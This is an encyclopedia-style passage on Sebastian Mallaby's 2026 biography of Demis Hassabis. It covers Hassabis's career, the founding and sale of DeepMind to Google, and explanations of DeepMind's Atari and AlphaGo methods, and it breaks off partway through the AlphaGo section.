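# "The Infinity Machine", Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis

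## The book, its author and how it was reported

*The Infinity Machine: Demis Hassabis, DeepMind, and the Quest for Superintelligence* is a biography by the British journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He uses Hassabis's life to tell the history of modern AI. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory that opened in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. The book's publishers almost interchangeably use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. In the American jacket copy from Penguin Random House (2026), Hassabis pursues "artificial general intelligence", while in the British copy, reprinted in October Books' *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he founds DeepMind for the sake of "artificial superintelligence".

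Hassabis grew up in north London, the son of a Chinese-Singaporean mother and a Greek-Cypriot father. At twelve or thirteen he ranked second in the world at chess for his age group, and at about sixteen he programmed a best-selling computer game, *Theme Park*. He studied computer science at Cambridge, later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its best-known programs are AlphaGo, which beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He was running Google DeepMind when the book came out, though his role changed later in 2026.

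Penguin Press published the book in the United States on 31 March 2026, at 480 pages and $32. Allen Lane, a Penguin imprint, published the British hardback on the same day at £30; October Books and the Times Bookshop (2026) both give that date. Some accounts say April, probably because much of the British publicity came then. Knowles (2026) reviewed the book in *The Spectator* of 18 April, under the title *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, and Audible dates a conversation between Hassabis and Mallaby to the same month. Penguin's New Zealand listing, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives 30 June for a trade paperback. Mallaby says the translation appeared in China a month before the American edition, with photographs and about three prefaces by Chinese commentators.

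### Mallaby, and why he chose Hassabis

Mallaby came to AI from finance and economics. He spent thirteen years at *The Economist* and eight at *The Washington Post*, where he was a columnist and a member of the editorial board, and he has twice been a Pulitzer Prize finalist. He is now the Paul Volcker senior fellow in international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute whose name appears on the book alongside the publisher's. Much of what he has said about his methods comes from the book's launch at the council, transcribed in its *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, where he told the audience that he had never written a line of code.

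*The Infinity Machine* is Mallaby's sixth book. *The World's Banker* is about James Wolfensohn, the president of the World Bank, and *More Money Than God* is a history of hedge funds. *The Man Who Knew*, a life of the American central banker Alan Greenspan, won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award, according to Penguin. *The Infinity Machine* was nominated for the Financial Times prize in 2026. *The Power Law*, on venture capital, came out in February 2022 and led directly to the new book. While researching it, Mallaby kept seeing Hassabis, a boyish, unassuming man, speak at European technology conferences on subjects ranging from Immanuel Kant to neuroscience and computer science.

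Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that he looks for a strong topic and a strong personality together, and that he worries more about whether somebody else has already written the book than about whether he can master the material. Hassabis offered both. He had wanted to build AI since he was about seventeen, when it could do very little, and he was still building it when it began to work, so his career spans the whole story. He is also unusual in being both a scientist and an entrepreneur. In UX Magazine's *Inside the Infinity Machine*, Mallaby contrasts scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who made the discoveries, with entrepreneurs such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who pushed the technology forward, and says that Hassabis did both.

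Telling the history through one person's life is a good choice, but it gives the most room to what that person worked on. Hassabis doubted the technology behind ChatGPT for years, and Mallaby says he regarded it as a dead end until 2020. The book therefore presents the kind of AI that most people now use largely as a rival's success, and Mallaby had to go outside DeepMind to find out how it came about.

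### The interviews

Mallaby approached Hassabis in November 2022. He told Ferriss that he made his pitch early in the month, but on a podcast transcribed as The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, he said it was the week before ChatGPT came out at the end of the month. AI Book Review quotes him as having "negotiated deep access" a week before the launch, so perhaps he made the pitch first and they reached an agreement a few weeks later. Hassabis agreed while AI was still a specialist subject and DeepMind seemed comfortably ahead. Mallaby then had close access to him during a period of pressure that neither had planned for.

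Mallaby and Hassabis met for two hours at a time over roughly three years, at least once at a picnic table in a north London park. Mallaby says he lost count after thirty hours and guesses the total at about thirty-five. The "hundreds of hours" of interviews cited in the British jacket copy also include those with Hassabis's inner circle, detractors and rivals. Mallaby says the whole project took nearly four years, and that he researched and wrote at the same time.

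Hassabis helped shape the portrait from the start. Before a dinner early in the interviews, he gave Mallaby some reading, including *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a boy who saves humanity from an alien invasion. Mallaby wondered whether Hassabis really saw himself that way and, if so, why he would admit it to his biographer. At the dinner, Hassabis told him that he identified with the hero. A cautious press officer would have prevented such a remark, which suggests that Mallaby had real access, whatever Hassabis hoped to gain.

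Mallaby also spoke to about a hundred other people inside and outside DeepMind. They include Suleyman, the co-founder who went on to lead AI at Microsoft and is now estranged from Hassabis; David Silver, the scientist behind much of AlphaGo; Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI; and Hinton, whom he questioned for two hours in a Toronto kitchen. Mallaby interviewed people who had worked with Altman but not Altman himself, which matters because OpenAI is DeepMind's main rival in the later part of the story.

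Mallaby used AI to help him understand the science. Before meeting a researcher, he would ask a language model to summarise that person's papers, explain how one led to the next and compare them with the work of someone he had recently seen. He told Ferriss that invented answers did not worry him because he was about to interview the researcher and could check. Such an interview is a good safeguard against made-up facts, but a weaker one against a scientist's own view of how much a paper mattered. Mallaby did the writing himself because he found AI "terrible" at anything longer than about 800 words and because he works out what he thinks by writing.

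### Who saw the text

Hassabis read the book before publication. When David Rubenstein, the council's chairman, asked about this at the launch, Mallaby described an arrangement he had first used with Greenspan. The subject may read the text and comment on it, but the book is independent. "I'm not promising to change a comma," Mallaby said. He does not mind the long and frank discussion that follows, so long as lawyers stay mostly out of it. Mallaby said Hassabis was "reasonably happy" with the result.

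By that account, Hassabis could object to the text but had no right to approve it. In support of this, the book includes a whole chapter that Hassabis disliked, about his long effort to free DeepMind from Google's control. Mallaby may still have chosen to soften smaller passages, as he did not tell the audience which, if any, he revised after their discussions. He also did not mention Google reading the text as a company, although he suggested in his remark about lawyers that the process could involve more than two people.

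*《哈萨比斯：谷歌AI之脑》* ("Hassabis: The Brain of Google AI"), a 2026 promotional article on the Chinese site Sina that shares the book's Chinese title, calls the book the world's only officially authorised biography of Hassabis. The article is a repost from September 2026 with a disclaimer that its content may come from an AI service, so it is good evidence of how somebody advertised the book but poor evidence of any contract. "Authorised" can mean that the subject cooperated, which Hassabis did, but readers often take it to mean that he approved the contents, which contradicts what Mallaby says. Several reviewers considered whether so much cooperation made Mallaby too kind to him.

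### Structure and vocabulary

Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) has an introduction, twenty chapters and an epilogue, followed by about forty pages of notes. Judging by their titles, the chapters are in broadly chronological order. The first eight run from "Destiny" to "Get Google", about DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. They include "The Jedi", named after what colleagues at Hassabis's first company called him for his powers of persuasion, as well as "Founding DeepMind", "Atari" and "Thiel trouble", which refers to the investor Peter Thiel. The next eight, from "Intuition" to "The power and the glory", include "Fermat for biology" and "Project Mario", the code name for DeepMind's talks with Google about an independent governance structure. The last four, "RaceGPT", "'We're cooked'", "Step by step" and "Comeback, and beyond", cover the contest with OpenAI. The epilogue is titled "Turing's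 champion".

The title of a middle chapter, "The agent and the transformer", names the two main technical strands of the story. Both use neural networks, programs that adjust many numerical settings as they train on data instead of following rules that a programmer writes by hand. Mallaby compares deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to reading every book in the Library of Congress, remembering all of it and cross-referencing it in one's head, which gives vast but second-hand knowledge.

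Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program, called the "agent", learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Mallaby's everyday example is a person who learns about a glass of water by lifting it and feeling its weight, or by turning it over and hearing somebody complain about the carpet. He credits DeepMind's early success to combining the two methods from 2012 onward, so that a system could draw on large amounts of data and also plan.

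The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the foundation of large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These neural networks are trained to predict text. Given a passage, a model predicts what comes next, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Mallaby told UX Magazine that Hassabis was frustrated by people who dismissed this as "just" predicting the next word. Mallaby agrees with Hassabis, arguing that a machine that can predict one word can predict the one after it, and before long a whole book. Sutskever told Mallaby something related, that the statistics inside a model capture the richness of human thought. Both are fair replies to the idea that prediction must be trivial, but they don't settle whether a model understands what it writes, which is what many of the critics had in mind.

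### The title, and the shadow of Oppenheimer

Mallaby has given two explanations of his title. The first concerns the number of possibilities in a problem. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 655* (2026), he describes AlphaGo and AlphaFold as machines that could make sense of a near infinity of data. A Go board has 361 points, so there are 361 possible first moves, 360 replies and 359 third moves, or nearly 47 million sequences for the first three stones. There are even more ways a protein might fold. These numbers are finite, but no computer could go through all the possibilities, so a program has to learn which ones are worth examining.

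His other explanation is about how machines reason. Older AI relied mainly on deduction, working out conclusions from logical rules. Neural networks work by induction, drawing general conclusions from examples, which goes wrong when there are too few of them. Someone who watches ten New Yorkers in the morning may decide that everyone drinks coffee, but would find exceptions after watching a million. Ideally, Mallaby says, the number of examples would be infinite. This explanation suits the finished book better because it covers language models as well as games and proteins. The first explanation is probably closer to how he got the idea, since he told Ferriss that the phrase began to form as he thought about AlphaGo and AlphaFold, before ChatGPT existed.

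Reviewers have interpreted the book's title in other ways. Knowles connects it with Hassabis's hope of building a machine that can unravel the "infinite mysteries of physics". That matches the motive Hassabis gives in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, where he speaks of drawing closer to "what might be called God". The review in The Wire traces the title to a conversation at the Royal Society in London, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks Hinton why he keeps building AI that he expects people to misuse. Hinton answers that the prospect of discovery is "simply too sweet". This exchange fits the title of the introduction, "The sweetness", better than it fits the title of the book.

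Throughout the book, Mallaby compares Hassabis to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it. The comparison covers both that compulsion and Oppenheimer's later inability to control how others used his invention. "He wants to do good, but can he be good?" Mallaby writes of Hassabis. He had asked something similar about Greenspan, who he believes understood the risks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

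Mallaby had expected to raise the subject of nuclear weapons tactfully, but he didn't need to. Altman likes to mention that he shares a birthday with Oppenheimer. Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and Mallaby recalls him calling the company the new Manhattan Project. The parallel is therefore partly the builders' own, and although it is a warning, it also flatters them by placing them among the great scientists of history. It is loose in one important respect, because Oppenheimer worked on a secret wartime programme for a single government that owned the result and decided how to use it, while Hassabis works for a company with commercial rivals. Google had bought DeepMind before most governments gave AGI any thought.

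## Hassabis from childhood to the sale of DeepMind, 1976 to 2014

Demis Hassabis was born in 1976 in Finchley, north London, to parents with little money. According to Knowles, his mother had spent time on the streets of Singapore as an orphan, and his father sold toys out of a battered Volkswagen. Mallaby told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Hassabis understood chess at four from looking at a board. When Hassabis was six, the English chess champion Leonard Barden watched him play and told his father that he had never seen a better player of that age.

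The family then organised its life around chess. At ten Hassabis took a year out of lessons to concentrate on the game, keeping up with school by reading textbooks in his bedroom, and by thirteen he was a chess master. His father, whom Knowles calls domineering, told him only to try his best. Hassabis took this literally and felt he had tried his best only if he had pushed himself "to the point just before death". Mallaby ranks him second in the world for his age, but the reviewer for *IEEE Micro*, a computing magazine, more cautiously places him among Europe's best under-13s. Neither names the ranking.

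His attitude to chess changed at a tournament in Liechtenstein when he was twelve. According to a review in the newsletter Millicosm, he resigned an exhausting game, looked around a hall full of brilliant people and decided that they were wasting their minds. tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary that mixes the book with outside material, states that he gave up competitive chess immediately. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that he became a master at thirteen, and Mallaby describes a slower drift towards programming, physics, biology and other games. Hassabis later won the Mind Sports Olympiad, a contest in several board games, five times.

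### *Theme Park* and Cambridge

Hassabis programmed his home computer, an Amiga, to play the board game Othello. At about sixteen, having finished school early, he joined the games studio Bullfrog and worked on *Theme Park*, in which the player builds and runs an amusement park. Mallaby's interviewer at UX Magazine recalls from the book that others at the studio thought the game sounded like too much work, but Hassabis was keen to take it on. Players could choose how much salt went into the food, and visitors fell ill if the rides ran too fast. Because the visitors had to respond to these choices, Hassabis was already programming large numbers of simple artificial characters. Mallaby says the game sold more than five million copies.

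Bullfrog's boss wanted Hassabis to stay at the company instead of going to university, and handed him a cheque. Mallaby says it was for more than a million dollars "in today's money", and that Hassabis never cashed it. The council's page about the book mentions a seven-figure offer but leaves out the adjustment for inflation. The cheque was probably for closer to half a million dollars, still a great deal for a teenager from a poor family to refuse. He had a Porsche at Cambridge, bought with his earnings from games.

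The same boss gave him *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about mathematics, music and minds, according to AI Book Review. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis took from it the argument that a large enough computer could do whatever a brain does, which persuaded him that he could build AI. Mallaby gave UX Magazine a different explanation, emphasising Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he described as showing that logic alone cannot explain thinking. The theorem shows only that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The first explanation is better evidence of what the book meant to Hassabis, because Mallaby reports it as Hassabis's own and admits that he himself got bogged down after 150 pages.

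Hassabis studied computer science at Cambridge from 1994 to 1997, when most of the AI teaching concerned logic and hand-written rules. He told Mallaby that he already doubted these were enough. He said people speak ungrammatically all the time, dropping words or changing direction mid-sentence, and others still understand them. This is a good objection to building a language system from strict rules, but he made it decades later, and people tend to remember their early opinions as closer to what turned out to be right. At Cambridge he also learned Go, played poker competitively and befriended David Silver, his future colleague at DeepMind.

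### Elixir Studios

After a year working for someone else, Hassabis founded his own games company, Elixir Studios, in 1998 and recruited Silver. London then had almost no venture capital. Mallaby says one self-described venture capitalist took Hassabis to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader.

Elixir's main project was *Republic: The Revolution*, a political simulation in which the player tries to overthrow the government of a fictional eastern European state. According to tianpan.co, the original design had hundreds of towns, thousands of political factions and about a million citizens with their own beliefs and routines. The game released in 2003 had one city and ten factions. Millicosm's reviewer describes a plan for only hundreds of characters, so the figure of a million may have been an early ambition or come from a source other than the book.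 Home computers of the time could not run what Hassabis wanted, and the game was a disappointment. The company closed in 2005.

The public saw little of this gap while Elixir was building the game. Mallaby says the demonstration crashed at the industry's biggest festival, but Hassabis told such a good story that people believed in the game anyway and funded it. Silver spent sleepless nights getting enough of the game ready to show, and eventually left, burnt out. For some demonstrations the team used souped-up machines with several processors, so audiences who saw the game run smoothly couldn't tell whether it would run on a home computer. Millicosm's reviewer complains that Mallaby does not connect these demonstrations with a later dispute over one of Google's Gemini models.

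Mallaby blames Hassabis for the failure. He told the council that Hassabis was so ambitious about the technology that he "killed the company by demanding too much from the engineering team". Hassabis's nickname, the Jedi, refers to the knights in *Star Wars* who can plant beliefs in other people's minds. According to the unofficial summary, the engineers learned that he would not take no for an answer, so they told him things were possible, which made him even more confident. The summary quotes him as saying later that "you can actually over-inspire people".

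Plenty of studios design a game that is too big for the machines, then cut it down within a few months. At Elixir, the cuts came years late because Hassabis's persuasiveness helped to keep money coming in and bad news from reaching him. This explains the delay better than hardware alone.

In a passage quoted by a reviewer on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby gives the nickname a moral side. He writes that Hassabis sincerely hated the idea of manipulating people but, with "Jedi-level charisma", could hardly avoid it. The reviewer credits this view to Silver and is puzzled by it, seeing no sign of such charisma. Most of the evidence for it comes from people it had won over, who worked for Hassabis or invested in him.

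Hassabis also learned useful habits at Elixir. Mallaby told the unSILOed Podcast that DeepMind's practice of assigning a tightly directed "strike team" to a problem came from video game development. He also traces reinforcement learning in part to games of the late 1990s in which a creature learned from whether the player stroked or slapped it.

### Memory, imagination and the doctorate

According to Millicosm's reviewer, writing rules for game characters had convinced Hassabis that such rules would never produce powerful AI. So he turned to the brain, the one working example of general intelligence. He took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, supervised by Eleanor Maguire, an expert on memory and the hippocampus.

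Doctors had long known that damage to the hippocampus causes amnesia. Hassabis studied whether patients with such damage could also imagine things that had never happened to them, and found that they could not. Remembering and imagining therefore seem to share some machinery, and the brain may construct a scene from stored pieces in both cases. *Science* magazine named the finding among its ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to tianpan.co. Studies of brain damage are good at showing that an ability depends on a region, but they reveal much less about how the region works, so the finding did not show how to design a program.

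In the summary's account, it did lead Hassabis to conclude that general intelligence requires an internal model of the world that can simulate what might happen next, and this conviction shaped DeepMind's interest in systems that plan. A person deciding what to do can picture several possible futures, including ones unlike anything in the past, and choose among them, which a program that only sorts images into categories cannot do.

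He also found that he liked scientific goals but disliked the slow pace of an academic laboratory, and that he preferred building models of intelligence to measuring it in people, according to the *IEEE Micro* review. This helps explain why he started a company to do work that resembled university research. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would have happily built AGI at a university if he could have.

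### Founding DeepMind

Silver was still upset about Elixir and had gone to Canada for his own doctorate, so Hassabis looked for other partners. At University College London he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written his dissertation on machine superintelligence and who helped popularise the term AGI. Mallaby attributes DeepMind's founding to a 2009 talk in which Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030. He calls the date "unbelievably spot on", though 2030 has not arrived.

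In a video of the talk, Legg smiles as he explains that such a machine might be beyond human control. When somebody in the audience asks how to stop it, Legg giggles as he repeats the question. Mallaby thinks he laughed because people find their own annihilation absurd, and absurdity is close to humour. He does not think Legg was being callous.

The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother and had no technical training. He had dropped out of Oxford, helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. Millicosm's reviewer writes that while Hassabis and Legg talked about protein folding and longer lives, Suleyman would talk to nurses and learn that they needed better pagers. The three started DeepMind in 2010 with a plan Hassabis summed up as "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything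 else."

Hassabis got little help from British investors. The closest he came to one was David Gammon, a financier whom Mallaby calls eccentric and who saw the search for AGI as a religious quest to find "God's algorithm". According to the *IEEE Micro* reviewer, Hassabis also got no British public research money, which the book doesn't mention.

### Thiel's money

In 2010 Hassabis and Legg went to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a gathering for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Legg knew Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them to Peter Thiel. Thiel had co-founded PayPal and ran the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He was also a strong chess player, and Hassabis decided to talk about chess first.

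Hassabis told Thiel that chess is so rich because of the balance between the bishop and the knight. Players usually value the two pieces about equally, but a bishop moves along diagonals, while a knight jumps to squares that the bishop can never reach. Thiel was interested enough to invite him to his house the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch there.

Mallaby has described the deal both as $2 million for half the company and as $2 million at a valuation of $4 million. These match only if the $4 million includes the new money, since otherwise $2 million would have bought a third of DeepMind. The unofficial summary gives the amount as £1.4 million, or about $1.85 million. But the pound was worth roughly $1.55 in 2010, so £1.4 million was about $2.2 million, and Mallaby's round figure is fair. He calls $2 million a derisory price for half of a company, but Hassabis had nobody else to ask.

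Founders Fund's most enthusiastic partner was Luke Nosek, who had also been at PayPal and had championed the firm's investment in SpaceX. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to California and compared backing an AI company in Britain to investing in Cambodia. Hassabis refused to move. "I wanted to show you could build a deep tech company in Britain," he told Mallaby. Nosek offered to fly to London for board meetings, and the firm invested.

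Thiel let individual partners at the firm follow their convictions, which helped DeepMind. He believed that voting would produce a portfolio of inoffensive companies, when nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few improbable successes. The approach worked well for a cheque of $2 million, but as DeepMind asked for more in later rounds, the other partners wanted to know what the product would be. The question exasperated Hassabis, who thought AGI would transform or replace every product. But it was a reasonable question, because a venture fund has to return money to its investors within about ten years and DeepMind had no date for earning any.

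By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing further because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong reviewer finds the second reason bizarre, since few people had heard of the company then. But it makes some sense for a man who only wanted to back ideas that others rejected. Many researchers came round to neural networks that year, after one called AlexNet recognised photographs far better than earlier programs.

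Despite Thiel's refusal, his firm stayed involved. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek kept promising Founders Fund would lead DeepMind's third large round, but that at the last minute it declined to lead and only contributed. A lead investor sets the price and reassures other investors, so losing one can cause a round to fail. According to tianpan.co, DeepMind had hoped for $65 million and raised just over $25 million, including $9.2 million from Founders Fund and $13.6 million from Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Mallaby's public accounts confirm the outline but not these amounts.

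### How the Atari system learned

While Hassabis was looking for money, his researchers were teaching neural networks to play games for the Atari 2600, a console popular in the early 1980s. Games suited this work because a score provides a constant supply of reward and a computer can play at any hour without breaking anything. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned from the screen image and changes in the score, without being told what a ball or an enemy looked like.

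The program first turns each colour image grey, then shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It stacks the last four images because a single still does not show which way a ball is moving. The stack goes into a neural network that scans it with small filters, combines the patterns they detect, and produces one number for each available action (4 to 18, depending on the game).

Each number is an estimate of the total future reward if the program takes that action now and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less. The program usually picks the action with the highest number, but sometimes picks at random in case another action is better. At the start of training all its moves are random, and over the first million frames the proportion of random moves falls to a tenth.

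After every move, the program can compare its estimate with what happened. The method is called Q-learning, and it uses a target made up of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen:

target = reward + discount × best next value

new value = old value + learning rate × (target − old value)

Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 2. The program moves left and earns a reward of 1, and the best action on the new screen has an estimated value of 4. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the old estimate was 2.6 too low. A learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of that gap, which raises the estimate to 2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 2.26. If the same thing happened again, the estimate would rise to about 2.49. Through repeated updates like these, a reward at the end of a long sequence gradually raises the value of the moves that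 led to it.

For a very simple game, a program could keep these values in a table. Atari games have too many possible screens for that, so DeepMind's network calculates the values from the pixels. Each update slightly changes the network's settings to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the target. This also changes the estimates for similar screens, so the program can handle screens it has never seen. However, one bad update can also make many other estimates worse. Earlier researchers had found that combining Q-learning with neural networks could make the estimates diverge.

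Consecutive moments in a game make this worse because they are so similar. If the program is mostly moving left, nearly all its new training data comes from the left of the screen, and it loses what it had learned about the right. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this through experience replay, a technique from the early 1990s. The program stored its last million experiences and trained on small random batches of them, which mixed recent moments with much older ones. The researchers also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring, but this meant the program could not distinguish large gains from small ones.

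The 2015 version of the algorithm, which DeepMind trained on 49 games, uses a "target network", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. This is a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while so that the target does not shift with every update. Many accounts also mention a target network, but the algorithm in the 2013 paper does not have one.

### What it could and could not play

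DeepMind tested seven games, using the same network design and almost identical settings for each. The table gives average scores from the 2013 paper, except for the human score, which is an expert's median after about two hours of practice on each game. "Best earlier program" means the better of two previous learning methods, both of which had more help picking out objects on the screen.

| Game | Random moves | Best earlier program | DeepMind | Human expert |
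|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The program beat the expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues call its play at Beam Rider close to human, though it scored only 55 per cent of the expert's total. At Seaquest it managed about 6 per cent. They attribute the weak results at Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategies, which make it harder to work out which early move earned a later reward.

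DeepMind's researchers claimed to beat all previous methods on six games out of seven. The exception was Space Invaders, where a program developed by simulated evolution scored 1,720 points in its best game, against 1,075 in DeepMind's best. By average score, the paper's table shows DeepMind ahead on all seven. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits the 2013 system with human-level play at six games, but the paper supports that for only three, or arguably four.

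In a well-known story, the program discovers how to tunnel through the side of the wall in Breakout and bounce the ball along the top. The unofficial summary includes this in the 2013 results, but the paper does not mention it. DeepMind's achievement that year was the generality of the method. According to *Learning to Play*, each game still needed a newly trained network, because a network trained on one game could not play another well.

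The system also had little to do with Hassabis's doctorate. It did learn from stored memories, but it learned the value of actions without building a model of the game, so it could not simulate what would happen if it tried something else. Planning through this kind of imagination came only in later projects.

### Google, Facebook and Musk

Hassabis was by then spending half his time raising money in California, and hated it. Selling to a company with enough money would let him go back to research. According to Millicosm's reviewer, Google became interested because of Elon Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Mallaby adds that Page's father had been an academic who worked on early AI.

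Musk knew Hassabis through Thiel, who had funded them both. In Mallaby's telling, Musk said his own project was the most important in the world, because people could move to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. Musk later tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk did not have the computers for it.

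Hassabis saw Facebook as a way to keep Google interested and speed up the deal. Over dinner at his house in California, Mark Zuckerberg told Hassabis that AI would be central to Facebook. After about an hour, Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand why AI mattered more than the other technologies. The test was clever but unfair, since a host may simply be agreeing with his guest. Mallaby also says that Hassabis did not much like Zuckerberg and had gone there for "a plan B", so the dinner probably confirmed his existing preference for Google.

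The LessWrong reviewer reports from the book that Facebook offered more money than Google. According to tianpan.co, Facebook offered less per share but large bonuses for the founders. Both accounts could be true, in which case Hassabis gave up money by choosing Google, while DeepMind's other shareholders received more.

Google's main attraction was computing power. Page is said to have asked Hassabis why he would spend much of his career building the infrastructure for AGI when Google already had it. This was a strong argument to Hassabis, who wanted the science more than the company. Google also let DeepMind stay in London and accepted safety conditions that later became the subject of a long struggle.

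Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Mallaby gives the price as £400 million, or $658 million, and elsewhere as $650 million, the figure Knowles also uses. AI Book Review gives a lower figure, a "mere $500m". According to tianpan.co, Google's negotiator had started from about $10 million for each of thirty to forty core researchers, which implied $300 million to $400 million, well below the final price. Hassabis received $136 million, about a fifth of the total. DeepMind had no product or revenue by then, but it had published the Atari paper the month before, which Knowles overlooks in remarking that the company had done nothing of note.

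### Did Britain sell too early?

People in London's technology industry often tell Mallaby that the sale was a tragedy, and that Britain let an American company buy a potential national champion for too little. AI Book Review lists DeepMind among the many British technology companies sold abroad, along with the chip designer Arm and the software company Autonomy.

Mallaby's answer is "no, rubbish". He concedes the price was a bit low, but says Google then put almost $1 billion a year into DeepMind's research for a decade. That comes to nearly $10 billion, about fifteen times what it paid for the company. The researchers stayed in London, and some have since left to start AI companies there that are raising billions of dollars. He calls the sale "a cunning British trick" to get Americans to pay for British research.

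This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Britain lost its scientists, but a weaker one to those who care about ownership. In return for its $10 billion, Google owned the resulting technology, took any profits and had the final say over how to use it. A country can gain a great deal of research and still lose control of what its researchers make, and the phrase "national champion" is about that control.

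It is harder to judge whether DeepMind could have stayed independent. The *IEEE Micro* reviewer finds it difficult to imagine another path, because so few companies could pay for the necessary computers. The LessWrong reviewer thinks independence would have been hard but possible, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both raised enormous sums without first selling to a larger company. But they raised most of that money after investors had seen what language models could do. In 2013 Hassabis had a system that played seven Atari games to show investors, and his most sympathetic backers had just declined to lead the next funding round.

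## AlphaGo and AlphaFold, 2014 to 2024

After the sale, DeepMind used Google's computers to take on Go, a Chinese board game about 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Hassabis and Silver had talked at Cambridge about programming a computer to play Go. Silver later co-wrote MoGo, which in 2008 became the first program to beat a professional, though only with a head start, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026).

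### Why Go resisted computers

Mallaby's count of nearly 47 million ways to place the first three stones gives a first idea of Go's difficulty. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) assume about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. The equivalent figure for chess is 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³. Hassabis usually quotes 10¹⁷⁰, the number of possible board positions in Go.

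Go's size is only part of what makes it hard for computers. No computer can search all of chess either, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue looked some way ahead and scored the resulting position with a formula that people had written. Such a formula works in chess partly because a player with an extra rook is usually winning. Nobody had managed to write a good formula for Go, because the stones are all alike and the strength of a group may not become clear for a hundred moves.

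Earlier Go programs got around this by playing out thousands of quick, partly random games from a position and counting how many each side won. This technique, called Monte Carlo tree search, made them as good as a strong amateur.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks to pick out the moves worth considering and judge who was winning, both of which a good player does at a glance.

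A "policy network" proposes the moves. Silver and colleagues gave it 30 million positions from an internet Go server and trained it to predict the human expert's next move. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training adjusted its settings to make moves that had led to wins more likely. It won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

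A "value network" estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games. Because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, the network memorised the results and did much worse on games it had not seen. Similar consecutive screens had caused a comparable problem in Atari games. The researchers fixed the problem by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

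During a match, AlphaGo makes many passes through a branching tree of possible continuations. On each pass it follows the moves with the highest scores. Leaving out a scaling factor, the rule is:

score = average result so far + bonus

bonus = policy network's probability ÷ (1 + number of earlier visits)

When a pass reaches a new position, AlphaGo takes the value network's estimate and also plays one game to the end with a much simpler, faster program. It averages the estimate with the game's result and uses that average to update its evaluation of every move on the path to that position.

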